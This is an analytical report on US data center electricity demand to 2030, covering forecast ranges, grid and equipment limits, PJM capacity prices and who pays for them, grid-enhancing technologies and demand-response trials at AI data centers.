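| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | Growth scenarios | US | Share of generation | 10% (14% in high scenario) |
| IEA | 2026 | Equipment shipments | World | TWh used | 950 |
| Euronews, on the IEA | November 2026 | Stated Policies Scenario | World | TWh used | about 1,000 |

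451 Research's 2030 forecast of 728 TWh is only 12 percent above Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, but it implies much slower growth. It starts from 366 TWh in 2025, compared with about 234 TWh for Berkeley Lab, so use doubles in 451 Research's forecast and rises 2.8-fold in Berkeley Lab's. If use doubled from Berkeley Lab's 2025 figure, data centers would use about 470 TWh in 2030.

McCarthy (2026) reports another estimate for 2025, nearly 313 TWh, from the Energy Institute, an industry body. Estimates for that year range from 234 to 366 TWh, and differences in scope, such as whether to include cryptocurrency mining, may explain part of the range. Since estimates differ this much for a year that is already over, forecasts for 2030 are unlikely to agree closely.

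Forecasts of capacity vary just as much. BloombergNEF told Utility Dive that estimates of installed US capacity in 2030 span a range of about 100 GW and that its own estimate is near the middle. S&P expects more than 180 GW.

### Which states could pass 20 percent?

Data centers are so geographically concentrated that their share of national electricity use is a poor guide to their share in most places. Virginia was the only state where they used more than 20 percent of electricity in 2024, according to *Powering Intelligence*. Their share there is now above 25 percent, and EPRI expects it to reach 41 to 59 percent by 2030 (39 to 57 percent in the brief). Much of that growth comes from sites already under construction or in advanced planning, so it is more certain than growth in states where most projects are only proposals.

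In EPRI's Medium scenario, data centers also pass 20 percent in Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Oregon may have passed that level already, since *Fortune* puts its share at about 23 percent.

Texas isn't on the list, even though it has the second-largest data center demand in the country. S&P Global (2026) reports that 451 Research expects 13.5 GW there in 2026, compared with 16.6 GW in Virginia and 3.5 GW in Iowa. Texas uses so much electricity for other purposes that its data centers make up a smaller share of the total.

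Growth is now fastest in some of the newer markets. 451 Research expects demand to rise by more than half in Ohio and Iowa in 2026, and to more than double in Indiana. EPRI says developers look for large amounts of power, available land and quick permits, and that tax breaks usually influence where they build.

### Will supply limits hold growth back?

The strongest evidence for a limit is how slowly the grid connects new data centers. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW in one year, while Berkeley Lab's Reference Case requires an average of 17.4 GW of new interconnection capacity a year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

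If installed capacity grew by 10 GW a year, it would rise from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 97 GW at the end of 2030. Reaching BloombergNEF's 118 GW would take another 21 GW with on-site power. This is possible, since the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation for data centers by then, mostly in the United States. If average use stayed at 57 percent of capacity, 97 GW of data centers would use about 480 TWh a year, and adding 15 to 27 GW would raise this to between 560 and 620 TWh. All of these totals are below Berkeley Lab's Reference Case.

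On-site generation also has limits. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the load requires to keep the supply reliable, so supplying 21 GW would take 27 to 36 GW of generators. S&P Global reports that gas turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, even though turbines were already scarce. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants for data centers, but it found planned opening dates for only 56 percent of this capacity.

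Other equipment is scarce too, with transformers taking two to three years to arrive, according to the IEA. Grid Strategies says the United States built 888 miles of high-voltage transmission lines in a year, although a Department of Energy study had indicated a need for about 5,000 miles a year even without the new demand. Bank of America analysts cited by Utility Dive think the country could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity within five years, but expect regulated utilities to add only about 93 GW.

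Money could also become a constraint. An advanced AI data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. The IEA reports that the largest operators plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, almost all the cash their businesses generate. Smaller companies that rent out AI computing are more vulnerable, and by February 2026 their shares had lost nearly all of the previous year's gains. Their finances matter because BloombergNEF expects most new capacity to come from outside the four largest companies.

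Local opposition is harder to quantify. Bove (2026), in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*, reports that public opinion of data centers has fallen sharply. Even if a rejected project moves elsewhere, a two-year delay is enough to push many projects beyond 2030.

### Could the forecasts still be too low?

Recent forecasts of data center capacity have been too low. BloombergNEF says installed capacity at the end of 2025 was about 47 GW, 16 percent higher than it had forecast. In Texas, it had forecast 7.4 GW and the actual figure was 8.9 GW. 451 Research forecast 58 GW for 2025 and later counted 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global (2026). Construction hasn't slowed since. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialized AI data centers worldwide more than tripled in 18 months.

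These errors are weaker evidence about electricity use than they seem. The IEA's projection of worldwide data center consumption in 2025 was about right, even though companies built more capacity in the United States than forecasters expected. Capacity can grow much faster than consumption while new buildings fill up.

A better reason to expect high use is that companies can draw more electricity through their existing connections. With 97 GW of capacity and no on-site generation, data centers would still reach 649 TWh if they used 76 percent of that capacity on average. That is a big increase from 57 percent, but within the range implied by EPRI's scenarios for 2030. More efficient chips are unlikely to reduce the total quickly. Wilson told Marshall that even a much more efficient server would have to be adopted very quickly to make much difference by 2028.

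The evidence for supply limits seems stronger for 2030. Berkeley Lab's Reference Case requires either much faster grid connections or much fuller use of them. It is more likely to be too high than too low, though a figure near 600 TWh is quite plausible. Higher forecasts are more plausible after 2030, when manufacturers will have had time to expand production of turbines, transformers and memory chips. Similarly, the IEA has kept its 2030 projection almost unchanged but thinks use could exceed its central case after that.

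## Will data center growth raise electricity prices for other customers?

Data centers have already raised other customers' electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where power plants are in short supply. In most other places, they had little effect up to 2024 and may have lowered prices slightly. Their effect by 2030 depends on how fast companies can build new supply and on who pays for it.

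### What a retail price pays for

Energy charges pay for fuel and running power plants. Capacity charges pay plant owners to keep their plants available when demand peaks, whether or not the plants run. Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines, and distribution charges pay for the local wires, poles and substations that serve homes and small businesses.

In many states, one utility both generates and delivers electricity. The utility documents its costs in a rate case, and state regulators let it charge enough to recover those costs plus a return for investors. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, notes that regulators set household rates for a utility's whole territory. If a data center raises costs in one town, households there pay the same rates as households elsewhere in the territory.

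In other states, retail suppliers buy power in wholesale markets and pass the cost on to customers, while regulators set the charges for delivery. A wholesale market generally pays every plant the price offered by the most expensive one needed to meet demand, so a small increase in demand can raise the price of all the electricity sold.

### How new demand can lower or raise prices

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year. Its existing plants and wires cost $700 million a year, and each kilowatt-hour it supplies costs another 5 cents. A data center that would use 2 TWh a year then asks for service.

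| Case | Annual cost | Sales (TWh) | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.20 billion | 10 | 12.0 cents |
| Data center needs only new lines ($60 million a year) | $1.36 billion | 12 | 11.3 cents |
| Data center needs lines and a new power plant ($200 million a year) | $1.50 billion | 12 | 12.5 cents |
| Utility builds both, but the data center never opens | $1.40 billion | 10 | 14.0 cents |

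Existing customers pay 7 cents per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs. At that rate, the data center would contribute $140 million a year on its 2 TWh. The average price falls if serving the data center adds less than $140 million a year to fixed costs, and rises if it adds more.

Wholesale prices can rise much more sharply when supply is tight. Suppose a region needs 100 GW of capacity and the last plant it accepts is offered at $50 per megawatt per day. All accepted plants get that price, so customers pay about $1.8 billion a year. If data centers add 5 GW of demand and the next available plants are offered at $150, the original customers' bill triples to about $5.5 billion. The data centers pay less than $0.3 billion. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. In theory, the high price then leads companies to build new plants, which brings the price back down.

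### The Berkeley Lab and Brattle price study

*Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), by Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle Group, compiles public data on national, regional and state electricity prices and the costs behind them. The July 2026 update covers changes from 2024 to 2025 and from 2019 to 2025.

The average electricity price across all customer types rose 5.3 percent in 2025, or 2.6 percent after inflation. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the 2025 price, adjusted for inflation, was 3 percent higher than in 2019 but 6 percent lower than in 2010.

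Household electricity prices rose 33 percent from 2019 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the cost of local distribution networks. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues (2026) find in *Caught in the Current*, a Rhodium Group study, that investor-owned utilities' annual investment in distribution has risen 35 percent since 2019. Transformers cost 89 percent more than in 2019, and wire and cable cost 152 percent more. These costs fall mainly on households and small businesses, because large customers such as data centers can connect directly to higher-voltage lines. Data centers are therefore unlikely to have caused most of this spending.

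The study found that real electricity prices generally fell in the states where demand grew most from 2019 to 2025. They fell most in North Dakota, by 26 percent according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that real prices also fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. EPRI expects data centers to pass 20 percent of electricity use in each of those three states. Real prices rose most in California, Maine and the District of Columbia, where electricity sales shrank.

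### What the correlation can't show

The fixed-cost effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that demand growth lowered prices. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where they expect it to stay cheap, so low prices may have caused the growth. High prices can also reduce sales, for instance by leading customers to install solar panels.

Other costs differ between states. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues attribute 40 percent of California's price increase through 2024 to wildfires. That increase would have been large even without new data centers.

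The average price across all customers can also fall without anyone paying less. Suppose a state sells 5 TWh to households at 16 cents and 5 TWh to industry at 8 cents, for an average of 12 cents. If industry buys another 5 TWh at 8 cents, the average drops to 10.7 cents. Something like this may have happened in North Dakota, where the real residential price fell by only 9 percent.

The period also matters because regulated utilities usually start charging for a new power plant when it enters service. Customers may not yet have paid for plants that utilities began building in 2024 or 2025. Utility Dive reports that utilities asked regulators for $18 billion of rate increases in 2025, and that regulators approved 64 percent of the amount requested from 2021 to 2025. If regulators approve the same share of the 2025 requests, the increases would total about $11.5 billion, or a little under 0.3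 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over all US electricity use.

### Studies that try to isolate data centers

Because data centers may choose states with cheap electricity, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses the length of highway planned for each state in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centers are. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables, but planners in 1947 could not have known today's electricity prices. The paper then estimates how much of the price difference between states came from the predicted data centers, after adjusting for population, economic output and region.

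One study found that data centers lowered residential electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. It reports a 3.5 percent fall for each doubling of data center capacity, but its equation uses logarithms, so the coefficient implies a 2.4 percent fall. The effect is about half as large when using only data from 2019 on.

The highway method assumes that the highway plan is linked to electricity prices only through data centers. But a state's planned highway mileage also reflects its size and geography, which could affect the cost of power in ways the study's adjustments miss. Simple comparisons within states show an effect more than ten times smaller, close to zero. The study is therefore good evidence that data centers did not cause a large national price increase before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices.

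Ryu and Hiatt (2026) found a small increase instead. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, summarizes their study. Doubling data center capacity in a utility's territory is associated with a 0.62 percent rise in residential prices, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. The effect appears mainly at city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives. The brief suggests that these utilities are less able to protect themselves against swings in wholesale prices. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 percent of customers, show no significant effect.

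The same study found clearer effects in wholesale markets. In four large market regions, prices in a zone rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour, or about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, in the year after a data center arrived. Grid operators had to run more expensive plants to meet the new demand. Hiatt cautions in the brief that the retail results are associations, and that prices in fast-growing areas may be rising for other reasons.

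The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper *Processing Power* supports the wholesale finding. It simulates which power plants run in each hour and estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 3 to 5 percent nationwide. Retail prices can still stay flat or fall. If energy makes up 5 cents of a 15-cent retail price, a 4 percent increase in the wholesale price adds 0.2 cents, and spreading the cost of wires over more sales could easily offset that.

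The two retail estimates imply only small price changes by 2030. If data center use grows 3.4-fold, as in Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, residential prices would fall by about 4 percent according to Watten and colleagues' estimate, or rise by about 1 percent according to Ryu and Hiatt's. But both estimates come mostly from years when the grid had spare capacity. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* makes this objection to Watten and colleagues' study, which ends before most of the AI building boom. Watten and colleagues themselves warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

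### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale markets for 67 million people in 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. It buys capacity in auctions before each delivery year, which starts in June. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists recent auction prices.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Price cap in force |
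|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | Yes |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | Yes |

Capacity costs added about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour to electricity prices in the region in 2025 and were expected to add another 0.6 cents in 2026. Most of the 2026 increase comes from the first jump in capacity prices, which applied for only seven months of 2025 but for all of 2026. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues call capacity prices a primary reason real electricity prices rose 9 percent in Pennsylvania and Maryland and 12 percent in New Jersey in 2025.

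PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost another $9.9 billion without the cap, Utility Dive reports.

The latest auction, in July 2026, cost $16.4 billion, although suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their capacity. PJM (2026) says it secured 6,831 megawatts less capacity than its reliability standard requires. PJM would therefore have smaller reserves to prevent blackouts, though blackouts aren't certain.

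Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38 percent. Across the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost to data centers, or 46 percent. It calculates these figures by comparing the actual cost with what the auctions would have cost if the demand forecasts had included no data centers.

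That comparison is reasonable for a single auction, because nobody can build a power plant at short notice. Over several years it probably overstates the effect somewhat, since lower prices would have led more old plants to close. The consultancy E3 reached an estimate of similar size, attributing about half of the 2025/26 price increase to demand growth (Beer, Chan and Patel, 2026, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*).

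Much of the demand behind these prices doesn't exist yet. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that forecasts of future data centers raised prices in the 2027/28 auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4 percent. If developers cancel projects, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity.

The association says in its headline that unbuilt data centers are costing customers $47 billion over three years, but that appears to be the entire cost of three auctions. By the monitor's figures, data centers of all kinds account for about $23 billion of it.

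High prices have so far brought little new supply, so they mostly benefit the owners of existing plants. According to Utility Dive, the July auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous auction. One reason, according to New Jersey's investigation, is that investors don't know how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change its market rules. Connecting a plant to PJM's grid also takes a long time.

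### How much of the 2026 increase comes from data centers?

Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up 46 percent from a year earlier. Utility Dive reports that PJM's market monitor attributes $10.48 of that price, or 9 percent, to data centers' effect on capacity costs. This is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using the US average of 865 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month toward this cost if its supplier passed on the full amount.

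Capacity costs from data centers therefore explain at most 28 percent of the increase, and only if all of the $10.48 was new in 2026. Data centers' total share is higher because they also affect energy prices and transmission costs. But energy prices have many causes, and total electricity use in PJM grew by only 2.2 percent. In Pennsylvania, residential supply prices rose 15 percent in 2026, and the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) attributes recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs.

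The $9 a month is much larger than Ryu and Hiatt's figure of less than $1, but the two estimates measure different things. Ryu and Hiatt compare utilities with more data centers to those with fewer. PJM's capacity price affects households in New Jersey as well as those near Virginia's data centers, so comparing the two would miss most of the cost. The higher prices also began only in June 2025, after Watten and colleagues' data end.

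### Who pays for new plants and lines?

State regulators are trying to make data centers cover the costs they cause, mainly through large-load tariffs, special prices and contract terms for very large customers. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues count 20 states that had approved at least one by March 2026 and nine more considering them.

Under Michigan's tariff, for example, a customer that wants more than 100 megawatts must sign up for at least 15 years and pay each month for at least 80 percent of the capacity it requested, even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum payments for all the remaining years.

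Under these demanding terms, a Michigan data center that requested 500 megawatts and drew 250 would still pay for 400. Data centers in Texas drew only about half the power they had requested, according to ERCOT. The terms give developers a good reason to request only what they need, which should also make the utility's forecasts more accurate.

Indiana has gone further in separating the costs. The utility NIPSCO won approval for a separate company that will invest an estimated $7 billion in power plants and transmission for data centers, to keep the cost out of other customers' rates.

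Utilities in both states project savings for their other customers. Data centers can lower other customers' bills as long as they pay more than it costs to serve them, because the surplus helps pay for the existing grid. In the example utility above, a data center that needed only new lines and paid 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay $80 million a year more than it cost to serve. If it also needed the new power plant, it would pay $60 million a year less than it cost to serve.

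It is hard to check whether real contracts produce a surplus. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues note that utilities often negotiate data center agreements in private, and that some states offer favorable terms to attract projects. A 15-year contract may also end well before customers have finished paying for the plant. If the data center then closes or moves, the utility must find another buyer or charge its other customers for the remaining cost.

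Tariffs also can't cover costs that arise outside the utility's territory. Gas turbines for plants opening in 2026 and 2027 cost $1,000 to $1,400 per kilowatt, but those for plants opening in 2030 cost $2,000 to $2,500. A utility replacing an old plant pays the higher price even if it serves no data centers. PJM also spreads the cost of some new transmission lines for northern Virginia's data centers across all its customers.

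A 2025 Oklahoma law lets utilities charge customers for a plant while it is under construction, which lowers borrowing costs but raises bills immediately. Oklahoma Gas & Electric asked to do this for two plants meant to serve data centers. Regulators refused because of the cost to customers, and the company appealed to the state's supreme court.

### Proposals before the federal regulator

States can't change PJM's auctions by themselves, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets. In March 2026, seven large technology companies pledged at the White House to protect other customers from the cost of powering data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because data center demand raises the capacity price for everyone.

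Bowring proposes a separate auction for data centers. They would arrange their own generation or buy capacity under 15-year contracts, and their demand would no longer count in the main auction. The governors of all 13 PJM states have also called for a separate capacity market for data centers. Separating the demand would address the price problem directly, but the region would still need the new plants.

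PJM prepared two proposals of its own. One is a "backstop" auction to buy about 6.8 GW, roughly equal to the latest shortfall. The other, "connect and manage", would let data centers join the grid sooner if they operate flexibly when supplies are short. In July 2026, PJM planned to file both with FERC within weeks and to hold the backstop auction in September if FERC approved.

FERC has also issued "show-cause" orders, which require the recipient to justify its existing rules or change them. In *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap for Third Straight Year*, Hong lists these orders among the regulatory risks for investors.

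PJM scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026. It is the last of four auctions subject to the price cap, so customers will have less protection afterward unless FERC approves an extension or new supply arrives.

### Prices up to 2030

Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues expect prices to keep rising significantly until 2030 unless governments intervene, and see no major force that would lower them. Data centers are only one reason. Growing natural gas exports tie US prices more closely to the world market, utilities are still replacing old equipment, and tax credits for wind and solar power are ending.

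In a modeled scenario where data center demand grows about 30 percent faster each year up to 2030, and 25 percent faster up to 2035, than in the baseline, the total cost of the power system in 2035 is 13 to 15 percent higher. Commercial rates fall by about 3 percent, while residential bills rise by about the same percentage. The fixed-cost effect can therefore still lower prices for some customers when the total cost rises, but households may not be among them.

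Other projections show much larger increases in wholesale prices. *Processing Power* finds that prices could rise 50 percent by 2028 if companies build the proposed data centers and use them heavily. EIA calculated that wholesale prices in Texas could rise almost 80 percent in 2027 if demand grew twice as fast as the agency forecast. Retail prices would rise by a smaller percentage because energy is only part of what customers pay for. If energy accounts for 5 cents of a 15-cent retail price, a 50 percent increase in its cost raises the retail price by 17 percent.

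Both are high-demand cases, and slow grid connections make them less likely. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) traces the effects of a large increase in data center demand on the Texas grid and finds that higher wholesale prices add more to residential bills than strengthening the grid does. A tariff that charges data centers for their own lines and substations would still leave households paying those higher wholesale prices.

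## Can grid-enhancing technologies and demand response ease prices?

Grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) and demand response can probably ease prices a little before 2030, and more where power lines are the bottleneck than where power plants are scarce. GETs are hardware and software that let existing power lines carry more electricity. Demand response means that customers cut or shift their electricity use when the grid is under strain. Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026), of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, make a stronger claim in *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, a commentary published in June. They argue that the US grid has a lot of untapped capacity, and that GETs and demand response could free it faster and more cheaply than new capacity could be built.

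Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the commentary, which presents only its authors' views. Google would benefit if data centers could connect to the grid sooner, though the authors also want large new customers to pay a fair share of costs. The commentary isn't a Berkeley Lab report, but it draws on the Berkeley Lab and Brattle price study and on discussions the Columbia center held in New York, Washington and Austin.

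Two of Millican and colleagues' price figures don't match that study. They give 2.6 percent as the real rise in household prices in 2025, but Berkeley Lab's figure is for all customers. They also present PJM's capacity cost increases for 2025 and 2026 as national. Neither error affects their argument about the grid.

### How grid-enhancing technologies work

Electric current heats a power line, making it stretch and sag toward the ground. Grid operators therefore limit how much current each line carries, traditionally with a fixed value that is safe in hot weather with little wind. Dynamic line rating instead sets the limit using real-time weather and sensor readings, so the same line can safely carry more on a cool or windy day.

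Power flow control shifts electricity from full lines to parallel lines with room to spare. Without it, electricity divides among the lines according to their electrical properties, not their spare capacity, so one line can fill before the others. If two lines can carry 1 GW each but 60 percent of the power takes the first, that line is full when the pair carries 1.67 GW. A device that evens out the split lets the pair carry 2 GW.

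Advanced conductors are wires that can replace the ones on existing towers. Most high-voltage lines have aluminum strands around a steel core. An advanced conductor has a thinner, stronger composite core, which leaves room for more aluminum and sags less when hot. Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way*, find that advanced conductors can carry about twice as much power as conventional wires. They cost two to four times as much, but replacing the wires on an existing line costs less than half as much per mile as building a new line.

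The doubling applies most directly to lines of up to about 50 miles, which make up 98 percent of US transmission segments. On longer lines, voltage and stability usually limit capacity rather than heat, so utilities would also have to add equipment such as substations.

Millican and colleagues count advanced conductors as grid-enhancing technologies. Chojkiewicz and colleagues treat them separately because new wires add capacity permanently, while the gains from dynamic line rating and power flow control vary with conditions and are typically "limited and temporary". That variation matters for prices because dynamic line rating adds the least capacity on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioning often pushes demand to its peak.

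### What have they achieved so far?

The best-known US result comes from PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility that uses dynamic line rating. Millican and colleagues, citing a 2025 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, report that the technology cut congestion by up to 65 percent on the monitored lines and saved more than $50 million. Congestion occurs when a line is full and cheap power can't reach customers, so the grid operator must run a more expensive plant closer to them.

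The 65 percent is a maximum for a few lines, not an average across the utility's network. The $50 million is substantial for an inexpensive technology, but PJM's July 2026 capacity auction cost $16.4 billion, over 300 times as much.

National Grid and Smart Wires, which makes power flow control devices, said in 2024 that such devices had freed 2 GW of capacity on National Grid's network in Britain and saved customers £390 million over seven years. National Grid is also installing dynamic line rating on 275 kilometers of lines, which it estimates could save consumers £20 million a year.

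These technologies help the grid move power but don't generate any. They therefore help most where cheap plants sit idle because a line is full, and less where a whole region has too few plants. That shortage is the main reason capacity prices in PJM are so high. Even there, extra room on the lines could let new plants connect sooner.

### Where the $180 billion comes from

The largest number in the commentary, a projected saving of $180 billion by 2050, is Chojkiewicz and colleagues' estimate for advanced conductors alone. Millican and colleagues attribute it to "strategic deployment of GETs", but it includes no savings from dynamic line rating or power flow control. Utility Dive's report on the commentary described the figure correctly.

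Chojkiewicz and colleagues estimated the cost of rewiring each of 53,000 US transmission lines and put the results into a model that finds the cheapest way to expand the power system. They ran the model with and without rewiring as an option, and with and without limits on how fast companies can build new lines. With building limited to its recent pace, rewiring allowed almost four times as much new capacity between regions by 2035. Total generation and transmission costs fell by 3 to 4 percent, or $85 billion by 2035 and $180 billion by 2050.

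The saving depends on the policies in the model, which include the clean energy incentives of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, the closure of all coal plants by 2035 and a ban on new conventional gas plants. Under those rules, a grid short of transmission has to rely on expensive gas plants that capture their carbon, so the cheap wind and solar power that rewired lines can deliver is very valuable. But tax credits for wind and solar are now ending, and developers are ordering gas turbines in large numbers. The saving under today's policies could be quite different, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

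The $180 billion figure also assumes "a robust build-out of new transmission" alongside the rewiring, according to a policy brief from the 2035 Report (2024) project.

Even if the $180 billion estimate is right, the saving is modest for each customer. Spread evenly over 25 years, it is about $7 billion a year, or less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at 2025 consumption. Speed is at least as important a reason to use advanced conductors. New US lines take more than ten years on average, while Millican and colleagues say crews can replace wires in months.

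### How a data center can cut its demand

Evolved Energy Research's *From Firm Load to Flexible Resource* describes three ways for a data center to draw less power from the grid. It can pause work that isn't urgent and finish it later, send work to a site in another region, or supply itself from batteries or generators. Each imposes a cost on operators, utilities or other customers.

AI training is well suited to delays because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from there. An operator can pause a job, give it fewer chips or cap the power of each chip. A paused server still uses some power, but under Berkeley Lab's assumptions about working and idle power, a full pause cuts the server's electricity use by about 71 percent.

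Batteries let a data center reduce its grid use without slowing any computing. To cut its draw by a quarter for three hours, a 100-megawatt site would need a battery that stores at least 75 megawatt-hours. Burnand and Hitchcock (2026), in *The Storage Solution*, point out that batteries can also provide backup power without the air pollution of generators. But generators can run for as long as they have fuel, which makes them more useful in a heat wave or cold spell that lasts for days.

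### Tests on real chips

Most of the measured evidence on AI data centers comes from DCFlex, a research program led by EPRI. Its first published trial took place at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used software from the startup Emerald AI to control 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs. On two days, during the local utilities' peak demand hours, the software cut the cluster's power by 25 percent for three hours. Power stayed below its starting level afterward, so the delayed work didn't create a new peak.

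The researchers sorted jobs into four classes, ranging from jobs allowed no slowdown to jobs allowed to lose up to half their speed over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments, every job stayed within its limit.

Millican and colleagues instead report "10 to 40 percent flexibility" during a simulated peak in the Arizona trial, citing a June 2025 *IEEE Spectrum* article. Colangelo and colleagues don't give that range, and the 25 percent in their paper is better documented.

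The trial was very small. Its 256 GPUs draw at most 400 watts each, or about 102 kilowatts in total, so the cut was no more than about 26 kilowatts, the average use of about 20 homes. The researchers had also measured in advance how each job would respond to lower power. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, although the utilities set the targets.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that removed one of these advantages, since the control software had no advance information about which jobs were coming. The trial ran a 130-kilowatt cluster for five days, during which EPRI and National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in a simulated emergency, and by 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours in other tests. It met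 every target, and the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* says the approach will help lower network charges over time. The trial measured power and computing speed, so it did not test that prediction.

Construction Dive reports a 20 percent cut in power use at an Oregon data center during simulated weather emergencies, again with Emerald AI's software. Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center* says DCFlex plans ten demonstration sites, some of which will also test flexible cooling. Results from other companies' software and from whole buildings would make the evidence much stronger.

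### Inference is harder to interrupt

In Phoenix, real-time inference was in the strictest class, and the software did not interfere with it, because a chatbot's users won't wait three hours for an answer. In one test mix, jobs in that class occupied 14 of the 32 servers. Assuming that all the servers drew similar power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by about 44 percent to reduce the cluster's total by 25 percent.

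This will matter more by 2030, when Berkeley Lab expects training to use only about 20 percent of AI server power. A data center with that mix couldn't reach a 25 percent cut by stopping all its training, so it would also have to slow or move some inference. Real-time demand is high during the day, which leaves less room for cuts on a hot afternoon than at night.

Some inference jobs, such as processing a large set of documents, can be delayed, and the Phoenix trial successfully slowed such jobs. Operators can also send requests to another location. Williams and colleagues tested this with two 80-GPU clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. When they capped the Virginia GPUs' power for three hours, a load balancer sent about 10 percent of the traffic to Chicago. Virginia users would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer, a delay few would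 notice.

The traffic came from a testing tool, though the paper's introduction calls it "live". The Chicago cluster's power rose by only 3.1 kilowatts. Moving work this way also requires spare chips at the other site, which companies short of chips may not have.

Moving computing work from Virginia to Chicago would relieve a crowded line in Virginia but do little about a shortage of power plants across PJM, because both places are in PJM's territory and draw on the same regional supply. Sending the work to Texas or the Pacific Northwest would help more with the shortage.

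### How much new demand could fit on the existing grid?

The most influential estimate comes from Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). Norris, Profeta and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover 95 percent of US peak demand. They assumed that each area can serve demand up to its past summer and winter peaks. They then added a constant new load and cut it back in any hour when total demand would have exceeded the peak for that season.

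The study's percentages are shares of the new load's yearly energy, not of the hours in a year. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's hourly results.

| Yearly energy cut | New load that fits (GW) | Part of it in PJM (GW) | Hours with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 13.3 | 85 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 17.8 | 177 | 71 | 22 |
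| 1% | 126 | 23.6 | 366 | 142 | 43 |

In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, data centers' average demand grows by about 47 GW from 2025 to 2030, well below 76 GW. Taken literally, the result means the existing system could serve all that growth if the new data centers cut back for about 85 hours a year.

The field trials don't show that data centers can do this. Colangelo and colleagues cite studies of this kind as evidence that cuts of roughly 25 percent, for up to 200 hours a year, could make room for 100 GW. But Norris and colleagues' estimate of 98 GW requires deeper cuts in 71 of the 177 hours. In those hours, software alone might not be enough, and most operators would probably need batteries or generators.

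Norris and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores transmission, so there may be enough power but no way to get it to the data center. They also acknowledge that it ignores how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output.

They also seem optimistic about spring and autumn. They assume the grid can serve its full summer peak in April, May, September and October, when utilities normally take plants and lines out of service for maintenance. A large constant load would leave less time for that work.

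Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study leaves out the reserves that utilities keep above their highest past demand, and it assumes that data centers run constantly at their maximum, which real ones don't. It is hard to tell which errors are larger.

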